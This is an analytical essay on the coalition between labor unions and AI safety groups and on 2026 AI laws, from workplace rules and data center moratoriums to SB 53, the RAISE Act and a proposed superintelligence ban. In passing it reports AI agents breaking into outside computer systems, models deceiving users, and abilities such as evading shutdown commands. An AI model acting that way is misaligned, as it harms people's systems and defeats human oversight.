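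Weingarten still gave economic security as one of her reasons, complaining that the race to build AI was being run with too little regard for ordinary workers. Her call is the strongest statement on frontier AI by a leader in this alliance, but she made it in her newsletter, not in a bill. The two movements have not yet clearly attempted the kind of joint lobbying that would have AFT and FLI lobbyists working together on legislation for a pause.

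## Whether the union and safety alliance can last

Unions and safety groups will use their money and political favors to advance each other's goals only if each gets something it couldn't get alone. Unions have members, votes and, in some industries, the power to stop work. Safety groups have very little of this. Transformer estimated that between a few dozen and a couple hundred people attended a March 2026 protest in San Francisco against the AI race. But safety groups have wealthy donors, and their staff can draft a rule on testing models, which few unions could do themselves.

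Engineers at AI companies could in theory offer both expertise and the threat of a strike. *Unions for AI safety?*, a forum post, suggests that a union across several companies could demand slower AI development because the engineers would be hard to replace. But American labor law would probably let the companies refuse to bargain over which models they build.

The two sides also want different things. *How Major Labor Unions are Positioning on AI* (Mills Rodrigo, 2025) reports that American unions have mostly said AI can benefit society if workers have a say in how employers use it. In *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026), Cornell labor researcher Arthur Wheaton says many unions will accept the technology if it comes with training and doesn't replace jobs. Safety groups mainly want to prevent a catastrophe, which an AI model could cause without replacing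 any workers.

Either unions or safety groups could therefore get what they want without helping the other. Shawn Fain, the president of the United Auto Workers, wants a 32-hour work week, which Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) describes as possible common ground with AI leaders. Employers could grant it, or guarantee every current job, while AI companies kept training more powerful models. Similarly, a safety group could win a testing law that did nothing about layoffs.

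### The argument for relying on workers

The most ambitious case for an alliance comes from two philosophers. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, argue that worker movements may be the most effective route to a ban on dangerous AI research. They are responding to a proposal by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne to let AI accidents happen and use them to win support for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred object that companies could dismiss a small accident as a fixable glitch, and that a very large one might come too late. A dangerous model might also behave well until nobody could stop it. Mass unemployment would be harder to explain away, so they put it in place of the accident:

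1. AI replaces workers in many industries quickly. People need time to find work or retrain, and some give up because AI might take the next job too.
2. The speed makes workers see themselves as victims of the same shock. In a slow transition, many would blame themselves for not learning new skills, and governments could quiet them with small concessions.
3. Unions turn the anger into demands to restrict AI. Small businesses and employers' organizations join them if they also stand to lose.
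4. Labor movements in different countries push their governments to sign and enforce a global ban on frontier research.
5. AI stays at a level that can't threaten more jobs, which also protects humanity from more powerful systems.

The weakest premise is that people who have lost work will demand an end to research. The models that replaced them would already exist, so a freeze on new ones wouldn't bring their jobs back. A ban on using AI at work might, and most of the limits unions have won so far restrict its use. Sterri and Skjelbred warn that a ban on deployment probably wouldn't stop research, because investors could keep funding it while they waited for the ban to be lifted. They use this point to argue against slowing automation early, but it applies equally to the deployment ban that angry workers would be most likely to win. Their argument works better for people who still have jobs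 and fear the next model will replace them, since a freeze would help them.

The global part of the argument is also doubtful. No European labor union signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, and workers in a country that is behind in AI may hope to gain from catching up.

Sterri and Skjelbred consider the objection that this would come too late, since a model could be dangerous long before employers used it widely. They reply that frontier models cost so much that companies have to keep selling products to convince investors, so automation should spread before models threaten humanity. But investors can fund a company for years because they expect later profits, and companies can sell AI that doesn't replace anyone. AI agents broke into outside computer systems in the summer of 2026, and American unemployment was only 4.0 percent that November. Those break-ins were far from a threat to humanity,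 but they suggest that models can develop dangerous abilities before AI causes mass layoffs.

The argument also makes it harder to justify working with unions. If only a sudden shock will mobilize people, safety advocates might do better in the short run to support faster automation and oppose labor protections, taxes on AI deployment and basic income. "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion," Sterri and Skjelbred write. They concede that this is ethically dubious but think it is easier to justify than allowing accidents, because society normally lets companies replace workers with machines. They also warn that high unemployment could produce an authoritarian government or leave more skilled people willing to misuse AI.

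The plan would require one part of the safety field to speed up automation while another allied with the unions. Sterri and Skjelbred leave open whether anyone could do this without the plan becoming public and failing as a result. A union that discovered its ally had been lobbying against help for the unemployed would surely leave. The safety groups in the actual alliance have done the opposite, as when Encode and FLI signed labor's letter to Congress.

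### A bill that loses its job clauses

Suppose a state senator introduces a bill that would make developers test frontier models for dangerous abilities. It would also make employers give 90 days' notice before replacing staff with AI, and pay for retraining. The bill needs 21 of the senate's 40 votes but has only 17. Six more senators offer to vote for it if the sponsor removes the job clauses. Four of the original 17 will vote however the unions ask.

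| Version of the bill | Unions' position | Votes in favor |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and jobs | Support | 17 |
| Testing only | Neutral | 23 |
| Testing only | Oppose | 19 |

If sponsors drop the job clauses from a joint bill, the safety groups can still get their testing law as long as the unions don't fight it. The safety groups would be strongly tempted to accept, because they would get no testing law if the bill failed. The unions could block the reduced bill, but this would gain their members nothing now and would only make sponsors more careful about dropping job clauses next time.

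A union of call center workers would probably leave the coalition, because its officers could no longer explain to members why they were spending time on the bill. The actors' union might stay, since it supported California's SB 1047, which offered actors no special protection. The AFT might stay too, since its president wants a pause in frontier AI. The remaining unions would be those that care about catastrophic risk for its own sake, which are probably a minority.

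Business groups might also offer the opposite trade, accepting the notice period and retraining if the testing rules were dropped. Most unions would find that hard to refuse, and the safety groups would have no reason to keep lobbying.

California avoided this choice in 2025 by putting the two subjects in separate bills. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the frontier AI bill and vetoed the workplace bill. SEIU and Encode still signed the same letter to Congress the following May, so the veto didn't end their cooperation. But the veto was Newsom's decision, and a union would probably be much angrier if an ally traded away the union's clauses.

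### The building trades

Construction unions already have a deal with the AI companies. Data centers provide at least 40 percent of the hours worked by members of the building trades council in Columbus, Ohio, and at least half for an electricians' local around Washington, D.C., union officials told Fortune (2026) in May. These workers move from project to project, and if nobody is building, they are "basically on unemployment", Todd Vachon of Rutgers University said in Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use*.

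North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), a federation of 14 trades, has signed agreements with Meta, BlackRock and OpenAI to fund apprenticeships and put more union members on data center projects. In April, NABTU (2026) announced the first project labor agreement (a contract that sets working terms for a whole construction project) under its deal with OpenAI, for a site in Michigan. Labor Notes' *On Data Centers, Construction Unions Inch Toward Compromise* (2026) reports that, in return, union officers encourage members to attend heated county hearings in work clothes.

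In September, five unions, including the electricians, plumbers and ironworkers, joined OpenAI, Blackstone and other companies in the American Infrastructure Alliance. *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the alliance plans campaigns in seven states to head off data center moratoriums in 2027. A safety group that supports a moratorium will therefore face opposition from union members at hearings.

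Don Slaiman, an official of the Washington electricians' local, argues that if unions refuse data center work, it will move to states with weaker unions. Stephen Lerner, who has organized workers for 50 years, replies in Portside's *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026) that the boom may be a mirage. About 80 percent of American construction workers belonged to unions at the end of the Second World War, and only 11 percent of building trades workers do now. Lerner says that building the Washington subway in the 1970s and 1980s absorbed union workers while ordinary construction in the area went non-union, and that data centers could have the same effect. His warning about the long run is reasonable, but it doesn't give an apprentice in Columbus another source of work this year.

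Some members have their own complaints. An electrician on an Amazon site at the edge of Silicon Valley told Labor Notes about 58-hour weeks. An apprentice in Columbus said data center sites were hiring almost no experienced electricians who could teach newcomers. Leaders of the nurses', flight attendants' and office workers' unions want limits on data centers, mostly because they fear automation, surveillance and union-busting. Unions disagree with each other about data centers at least as much as they disagree with the safety groups.

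The building trades do accept some regulation. In January, NABTU (2026) backed Senator Chris Van Hollen's Power for the People Act, praising its protections for the workers who build data centers. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) suggests that these unions could use their position to demand safety measures from AI companies, along with job protection and a share of the profits. So far, their published agreements seem to be about training and hiring rather than these demands.

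Safety groups could keep some construction unions on their side by asking for tests, audits and incident reports, which don't stop anyone from building data centers. A district council of the Iron Workers supported SB 53 in 2025, a year before the national union joined OpenAI's alliance. Safety groups would probably lose these unions if they called for a long pause in frontier AI, because a pause would reduce the need for new data centers.

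### Billionaire donors and nationalist allies

Safety groups have taken a lot of money from rich people in the technology industry. FLI received $10 million from Elon Musk in 2015 and about $665 million in cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum network, in 2021. In the World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026), Joseph Kishore complains that FLI had taken money from the same billionaires whom speakers at its conference called oligarchs.

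Less radical people share the suspicion. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher quoted by Transformer, imagined learning that people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies. Much of the early money for AI safety came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. A former Biden official said that people on the left in Washington think effective altruists are "the devil".

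The same donors also face attacks from the right. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Open Philanthropy, funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, of paying to spread fear of AI. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that AI had enormous potential and that leaders across the political spectrum shared the organization's concern about the risks.

Unions have a fair reason to be wary of safety groups, because union officers answer to members who pay dues, while a safety group's staff depend on a few donors who could change their minds. Still, a donor's wealth doesn't make a warning false, and a ban on superintelligence would restrict Musk's own AI business too. Safety groups also have a reason not to fund union campaigns. Leicht argues in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* that the Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws in 2025 partly because opposition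 to it looked like a real grassroots movement. If safety donors had visibly organized that opposition, politicians could have dismissed it. Union support is valuable to the safety field for the same reason, and would be less valuable if the field had paid for it.

Kishore's main charge is that AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler, Randi Weingarten of the AFT and Bernie Sanders made the far right respectable by sharing a platform with Steve Bannon. He reports that Shuler and Weingarten spoke at the September conference. Amy Kremer of Humans First, a group that campaigns against AI, also took part. Kremer had organized the rally in Washington on January 6, 2021. According to Spitfire News, Humans First organizer Joe Allen used to be a correspondent for Bannon's show and promoted the group's town halls on it.

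FLI treats this range of allies as a strength. Its spokesman Ben Cumming told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI was the only issue on which Bannon, Sanders, Ralph Nader and Glenn Beck were "fighting for the same thing". Conservative allies are also useful in practice, because a bill in a Republican state needs Republican votes.

Kishore writes for a Trotskyist outlet that is generally hostile to union leaders, so his article is poor evidence that members are upset. His point would still worry a union with many immigrant members. Senator Marsha Blackburn, another speaker, has promised mass deportations. A politician who agrees with a union about AI may still blame its immigrant members for taking American jobs. Unions can reduce the problem by supporting the same bill as the nationalists without appearing at their events. They would find it harder to stay in a coalition that started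 blaming immigrants for layoffs.

### Whether to lead with jobs or extinction

Few people outside the safety field worry most about extinction. In a 2025 Seismic poll cited by Transformer, extinction ranked last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) concludes that talking directly about extinction is unlikely to build the popular movement that regulation needs, and recommends starting with harms people can already see.

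Alex McCoy, who works on building support from the left for Humans First, expects people to turn out for protests about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers. In his view, these problems all stem from something safety advocates also worry about, which is that a few investors and executives have enormous power and nobody to restrain them. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, cares most about extinction but thinks advocates "have to take side roads to get to the destination". A union might reasonably ask whether Sherman would still support its work on jobs once he had the protections against extinction that he wants.

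Leicht expects a popular movement to lose sight of AI safety, because jobs, the environment and dislike of big companies are easier causes to rally people around and would gradually take over. Useful safety rules also have to change as the technology does. Leicht points out that a movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would have had an unworkable demand two years later. Road safety campaigners can count deaths and switch from seat belts to speed limits, but nobody can observe whether the risk of extinction from AI has fallen.

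McCoy replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway and that the groups that organize will shape the law, so staying out of politics would leave out the safety field's concerns. This seems right, but it doesn't show that people who organize over jobs will also fight for model testing. The survey experiment by Battiston and colleagues gives some reason for doubt, since a warning about jobs made people mention job losses more often, but not other dangers from AI.

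*AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, another forum post, proposes concentration of power as the shared message and recommends that safety advocates go to union halls and churches and talk to people as equals. With this message, safety advocates would not have to pretend that jobs are their main concern. But it is vague enough that disagreements within the alliance could stay hidden until someone has to write a bill.

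Leicht objects to a single mass movement, but not to working with unions. He prefers several narrow organizations, each speaking for a real constituency on its own issue, and gives labor as an example. A union could then campaign mainly on jobs and a safety group on catastrophic risk, and the two could cooperate on bills that served both.

### What would hold the alliance together

The alliance should be most stable where neither side can win without the other. Their shared defense of state AI laws against federal preemption nearly meets that condition. Even there, Congress could split them by offering safety groups a national testing law in return for overriding state rules on workplace AI, or by offering unions national workplace protections in return for overriding state safety laws. To keep the alliance together, each side would have to refuse the deal that favored it.

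Such a refusal would be difficult, so both sides would need to agree in advance which clauses they won't trade. In the 40-seat senate, the safety groups would have to turn down a testing law that already had 23 votes. They might do so if they expected to need the unions for several more bills, but probably not if they thought a catastrophe was a year away. A union facing immediate layoffs would probably not turn down a jobs bill either. The alliance is therefore more likely to survive a slow series of state bills than a sudden crisis, when an agreement would matter most.

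The alliance would also need to leave data center construction out of its joint demands or accept the loss of most building trades unions. Each side would have to pay for its own campaigns and be open about its donors. Union leaders would need occasional gains to show their members, such as a notice period or whistleblower protection, because few members will judge them by whether the risk of extinction falls.

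The September conference launched a coalition of more than 50 organizations to lobby in the state legislative sessions that begin in January 2027, according to the World Socialist Web Site. If its members assign paid staff to the same bills, they will soon have to decide how to respond when a legislator offers to pass only part of a bill.

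## Which laws the backlash produces and whether they reduce catastrophic risk

Suppose that a company is training a model that could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. A law against letting software decide which workers to fire would do nothing about that model. A county's ban on data centers would do nothing either, unless it left the company short of computing power. Politicians call all of these measures AI regulation, so it helps to ask three questions about each one:

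- Does it act on the development of dangerous models, by changing how companies train or release them?
- Does it give the government information about such models, or the power to inspect them?
- Would it survive a change of mood, if voters calmed down about AI or became angrier about something else?

How long a law lasts matters because a dangerous model may arrive years after the layoffs or electricity bills that made people angry. A law that stays in force until it is repealed can outlast that anger, while a temporary law needs new support each time it expires.

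| Law or bill | Status | Acts on development? | Informs the government about dangerous models? | Likely to outlast the anger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace rules such as SB 7 | Vetoed in October 2025; successors introduced in 2026 | No | No | Probably |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Introduced in the Senate in November 2025 | No | No, only about jobs | Probably |
| Data center bans and moratoriums | In force in New York and many towns and counties | Only by limiting computing power | No | Permanent bans might, moratoriums won't |
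| Taxes on computing or automation | Proposed | Only by raising costs | Perhaps, about who has computing power | Probably, because they raise money |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | In force since January 2026; due to take effect in January 2027 | Slightly | Yes | Probably, unless Congress overrides them |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Unveiled in September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Depends on who runs the new agency |

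### Rules for employers

By the spring of 2026, fear of AI job losses had produced very little radical legislation in the states. For *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, Andrew Hall used coding agents to collect the AI bills that state legislators had proposed or passed over three years. Many dealt with specific, immediate problems, especially child safety and schools. Most of the labor bills limited how employers could use AI to monitor workers or to decide whom to hire and fire. Most Democratic bills covered these subjects, while Republicans preferred to collect data, encourage reports on AI's effects on jobs, and coordinate workforce planning.

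Hall found no state or federal bill that proposed populist measures in response to the prospect of mass job displacement. That seems right for the states but less so for Congress, where Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had already introduced a bill for a national moratorium on data centers, partly to protect workers from displacement.

California's SB 7, which its supporters called the No Robo Bosses Act, is typical of the modest bills. It covered software that makes or assists decisions about hiring, discipline and dismissal. The bill would have required employers to tell workers in advance that they were using such software, and barred them from relying on it alone to discipline or fire anyone. A person would have had to review the decision using other evidence. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on October 13, 2025, objecting that the notice rules would burden even businesses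 that used harmless tools.

Even if Newsom had signed SB 7, employers could still have replaced workers with AI, as long as a human made the decision. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 7, introduced a successor, SB 947, in 2026. Another bill that year, SB 951, dealt with replacement more directly by requiring employers to give 90 days' notice before AI displaced their workers. Notice gives workers time to look for another job but doesn't prevent the employer from replacing them.

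None of these bills would give the government information about frontier models. They might last a long time, because employers get used to routine personnel rules and unions defend them, but rules on dismissals do nothing to stop a model from helping someone make a virus.

National rules for AI at work looked unlikely in April 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026) attributed this to narrow majorities in Congress and an administration that wanted less regulation. The White House framework left out workplace safety and discrimination but asked Congress to protect people against unauthorized digital replicas. Labor scholars expected unions to win protections in contracts first and lawmakers to copy them later. That could take years, and the resulting laws would cover the subjects unions bargain over, which don't include testing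 frontier models.

### Counting the layoffs

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. It would require publicly traded companies and federal agencies to report to the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off because of AI, how many they had hired because of it, how many posts they had left empty, and how many workers they were retraining. The department would publish the results.

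The count of unfilled positions is the most useful part, since most of the job losses that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among young workers came from reduced hiring. But the figures would depend on employers' explanations, as the existing layoff counts do. An employer that cuts its marketing team from 50 people to 40 may have bought an AI system, lost a client and decided to save money in the same quarter.

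Hall thinks measuring AI job losses should come before any ambitious plan for redistribution, because nobody knows precisely how many jobs AI has taken. Good figures might also make it harder for politicians to blame immigrants for those losses.

The act would give poor warning of a catastrophe, though, because a model can be dangerous before it replaces any workers. The reports would probably continue if public opinion shifted, since few people campaign against collecting employment statistics. But the bill expires if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

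### Bans and moratoriums on data centers

The most forceful demands in 2026 concerned data centers. On November 3, voters favored limits on them in 40 of 41 local measures, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). The measures they approved included five complete bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. They also rejected 13 measures that would have allowed or endorsed data centers.

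Using a wider count, the pollster Lundry (2026) found in *Data Center Doldrums* that 46 of 47 measures went against data centers. About 260,000 people voted on the measures, and 73 percent chose restriction. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80 percent voted to overturn four rezonings for a data center, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, on a measure that would have required a review and a public hearing before large industrial projects could be approved. That measure didn't mention data centers by name.

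Voters were more willing to restrict data centers when they could picture what they were voting on. Support for restriction averaged 79 percent in votes on specific projects but only 51 percent in five votes on procedures, such as adopting zoning or requiring a public vote on large developments. Five votes are too few to prove much, but most AI safety law consists of procedures, so its supporters can't assume that anger at a data center will become support for incident-reporting rules.

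McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026) reported in August, before the election, that more than 100 local governments had enacted bans or other restrictions on data centers, which had blocked or delayed an estimated $64 billion in projects. Legislators in at least 15 states had introduced moratorium bills.

Most of the state bills failed or stalled. Maine's legislature passed one, but the governor vetoed it because it made no exception for a data center planned at a closed mill in Jay, as Stateside's *The Rise of Data Center Moratoria* explains. South Dakota's legislators rejected a statewide pause and instead protected local governments' power to regulate or ban data centers, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation.

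New York went furthest. In June its legislature passed a one-year moratorium on state permits for data centers using more than 20 megawatts at their peak, according to a briefing for the North Dakota Legislature. On July 14 Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order that paused projects above 50 megawatts. During the pause, state officials are to study the effects on the grid, water, air quality and climate goals, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). AI safety isn't on that list, so the state could lift the moratorium without having learned anything about frontier models.

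More states may follow. Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia in November, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). All three states have many data centers.

The much more ambitious federal bill that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March would stop new AI data centers until national safeguards were in place. According to Converge Digest, a technology news site, those safeguards would have to ensure that AI products are safe and effective, protect workers from displacement, and keep data centers from raising electricity costs or harming communities and the environment. The bill would also restrict exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar protections. It comes closer to AI safety governance than New York's order because companies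 couldn't resume building until there were rules on AI itself. But Congress would have to agree on several difficult subjects before the moratorium could end.

### Why people oppose data centers

Fear of losing jobs to AI is one reason people oppose data centers, but not usually the first one they give. In a March 2026 Gallup survey, 71 percent of Americans opposed a data center in their area. When Gallup asked people in April to explain their views in their own words, half of the opponents mentioned the use of resources, mainly water and energy (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). About a fifth mentioned local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned economic costs such as higher utility bills. Worries about AI made up most of the rest.

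Jobs were more often a reason to support data centers than to oppose them. Of the people who wanted one nearby, 55 percent mentioned job opportunities. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), a June survey of 3,200 Americans, found the same division, with opponents writing most often about water, resources and the environment, and supporters about jobs, community and the future.

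People mention AI and jobs much more often when a pollster suggests the subject. In May, Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026) gave people a list and asked what they would think about if a company proposed a data center in their community. Job losses from AI or automation came third, at 44 percent, behind energy or water prices (59 percent) and environmental damage (50 percent). Only 27 percent chose more local jobs. The list probably reminded some people of a worry they wouldn't have raised themselves. The answers also don't show why people would oppose a data center, since someone can think about lost jobs but oppose the building because of its noise.

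Other polls about data centers and jobs can be misleading. *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy 2026) reports a Pew survey in which 24 percent of Americans thought data centers were mostly bad for local jobs, up from 15 percent in January. That question was about work in the area, so a respondent could have been thinking of a farm that closed to make room for the building rather than of AI replacing workers. Far more people thought data centers were bad for the environment (54 percent) or home energy costs (50 percent).

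Closer to the election, 23 percent of voters in a TrueDot survey that Lundry describes named higher electricity bills as their main worry about data centers, compared with 15 percent who named harm from AI. OpenAI paid for the survey and would probably prefer people to be angry about electricity rather than AI, but the Gallup answers show the same pattern. The survey also shows how easily a pollster can exaggerate the issue's importance. When TrueDot asked half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, 57 percent said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and only 33 percent said yes.

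Opposition to data centers is therefore only partly a backlash over jobs. A company could address many of the complaints without making its models any safer. In the Virginia survey, people who didn't support a local data center wanted a median one-time tax rebate of $10,000 to change their minds, although 22 percent wanted more than $1 million. The Rainey Center, a think tank, found that support rose by a net 31 points after voters learned that modern data centers recycle their water. People are easier to sway in a survey than at an angry town meeting, but a developer that offered cheap power, recycled water and a rebate might well be allowed to build.

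Public opinion on data centers can change quickly. Thubron reports in *71% of Americans now oppose data centers near their homes* that opposition to a nearby data center rose from 42 to 71 percent in nine months in Heatmap Pro's polling. If opinion swings back, permanent bans approved by voters might survive, but a six-month moratorium would already have expired.

### How much time a cut in computing power buys

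Developers need computing power to train frontier models, so a shortage of data centers could delay the model that can help make a virus. A simple formula gives a rough idea of how long. If computing capacity doubles every T months, then after t months it has grown by a factor of

2^(t/T)

Suppose that restrictions cut capacity to a fraction f of what it would have been, and that it then keeps growing at the old rate. Developers will reach the original level at a later time, t′, when

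f × 2^(t′/T) = 2^(t/T)

Taking logarithms to base 2 and rearranging gives the delay:

t′ − t = T × log₂(1/f)

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. If total capacity grows at the same rate, the doubling time T is nine months, and a 20 percent cut (f = 0.8) causes a delay of 9 × log₂(1.25), or about 2.9 months.

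| Cut in capacity | Delay if capacity doubles every nine months |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7 months |
| 10% | 1.4 months |
| 20% | 2.9 months |
| 50% | 9 months |
| 75% | 18 months |

Capacity is growing so fast that even a large cut would delay AI developers only briefly. Governments would have to eliminate three-quarters of the world's capacity to delay them by a year and a half. Halting all growth for 12 months would delay them by 12 months.

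The formula assumes that blocked capacity isn't built somewhere else. If local bans block 20 percent of capacity, but companies build three-quarters of that in other counties or countries, the net cut is only 5 percent and the delay is about three weeks. Many voters would accept some relocation. In the Rainey Center's poll, 48 percent wanted the United States to put local concerns about water and electricity first even if more data centers went overseas, while 28 percent preferred to make building at home easier. Moving data centers abroad could leave the American government with less control over the computers. The export limits in the federal moratorium bill are meant to deal with this, but would work only if the United States could stop other suppliers from filling the gap.

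A second assumption is that every use of computing power shrinks by the same proportion. A company that loses a fifth of its planned capacity could instead keep its largest training run at full size and serve fewer customers, which would not delay the dangerous model at all. But if the company had planned that run for a single very large site and a county blocked the site, the delay could be longer than the formula gives.

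The calculation also leaves out better algorithms, which let developers do more with the same chips. If algorithmic improvements halved the computing power needed for a given result every nine months, the two kinds of progress together would double effective capacity every four and a half months. The delay from a 20 percent cut would then fall by half, to about 1.4 months. If a foreign rival were only one month behind and faced no restrictions, the cut would delay the first such model anywhere in the world by at most one month.

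Three months could still be valuable if, for example, a government used them to finish a set of safety tests or a company used them to fix a flaw in its controls. Noor reports in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* that the sponsors of the federal moratorium wanted to allow time for strong national rules. A county that stops a data center to protect its wells may also provide a little time, but nobody is responsible for using it for safety.

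### Taxes on automation and computing

Proposals for taxing AI have come from senators and from some of the companies that would pay. According to Hall, OpenAI suggested a robot tax in April 2026, and Anthropic floated taxes on computing power in October 2025. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants higher taxes on corporations, capital gains and AI infrastructure such as data centers. Garekar reported in June that Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of AI companies.

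A robot tax reduces demand for AI by making it more expensive to replace workers, but it doesn't limit what developers may build. A one-time tax on stock takes wealth from the owners without raising the price of the next training run, although investors might put in less money if they expected a second tax. A tax on computing power affects development more directly. If developers had fixed budgets and a 25 percent tax raised the price of computing by the full amount, they could buy 20 percent less of it, which would delay them by 2.9 months according to the delay formula. Keeping the tax in place for ten years wouldn't add to the delay, because capacity would keep doubling from the lower level.

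The records needed to collect a computing tax might be more useful for safety than the tax itself. A government would have to know who owned large numbers of AI chips and how much they used them. Safety officials could use those records to find out who was able to train a frontier model, but not what the model could do. None of the proposals seems to have this purpose, but a legislator could easily add it.

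Taxes often survive changes in public opinion because governments come to depend on the money. That could become a problem for safety, because a treasury that earned billions from taxing computing would lose revenue whenever another agency delayed a training run. Hall lists punitive taxes on computing, data center moratoriums, and bans on AI in whole industries among the poor ideas that politicians would turn to in a populist wave. Taxing all computing at the same rate would be a crude safety measure, since a hospital analyzing scans would pay the same rate as a company training a dangerous model.

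### The laws on frontier AI

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act deal directly with catastrophic risk, but neither is mainly a product of anger about jobs. Experts and AI safety groups did much of the work on them, with varying support from unions. Both became law in 2025, before most of the fights over data centers.

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that only the largest training runs pass. These developers must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessment. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death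 or serious injury. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

The RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced much of the text with rules close to California's. New York kept a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

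Under these laws, the company with the virus model would have to explain how it assesses biological risks and report its findings before releasing the model. If its published plan said it wouldn't release such a model, releasing it would break the law. But the company writes the plan itself and doesn't need either state's approval to release the model, so a company with a weak plan could follow it and still release a dangerous model. Without independent audits, California has to rely largely on what developers and whistleblowers tell it.

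The laws are better at informing governments than at controlling what developers do. SB 53 requires developers to report serious incidents, which they could previously choose whether to disclose to a government. Officials who receive several reports may notice a pattern that no single company could see, and a legislature could later use the evidence to write stricter rules. Unlike a data center ban, these duties still apply if a developer moves its computers to another state or country, as long as it remains subject to California or New York law.

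Both laws should stay in force if public anger falls, because they didn't depend on it. They have no expiry date, and some of the industry accepted them. The greater threat is that Congress could override them with a weaker federal law.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

The strongest safety bill of 2026 came from two politicians better known for warning about jobs. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it after a series of AI-powered cyberattacks, as Dahlkamp and Brugger (2026), in *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence*, reported, and unveiled the text on September 23. Its main provisions would:

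- ban the development and deployment of superintelligence permanently;
- pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules;
- make developers submit plans before building advanced systems and get approval before releasing them;
- punish people who broke the rules with up to 20 years in prison, and companies with what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

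According to the sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the department would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks or getting around a shutdown command. It would also help the State Department seek international agreements. The bill would ban systems with certain warning signs too. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists these as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people, or modify the system's own functions.

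This is the only measure here that would clearly stop the virus model. The department could reject the company's plan before training, find the dangerous ability during training, or refuse permission to release the model.

The definitions would be hard to apply. In the sponsors' summary, superintelligence includes any system that can match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The best models already match skilled people at many tasks, and researchers have repeatedly caught models deceiving their users. Read literally, the bill might ban products that millions of people use today. Casar said that it wouldn't pause all AI and praised the technology's potential for medicine, so the sponsors presumably want a narrower ban. The new department would have to decide which systems it covers.

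That decision also makes the bill vulnerable to political change. The pause ends once the department has written its rules, so a president who wanted faster development could appoint someone to write weak ones quickly, and an official who wanted no frontier AI could delay them for years. The permanent ban would be harder to remove because Congress would have to repeal it, but it would protect people only if the department was willing to classify a particular system as superintelligence.

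Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". The Stop Rogue AI Act, a far milder bill from that September, had a sponsor from each party. Common Dreams reports that it would ask a federal standards agency to publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely.

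Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, so the Sanders and Casar bill could at least get a hearing if reintroduced. President Trump could still veto it, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him.

### Whether job bills crowd out safety bills

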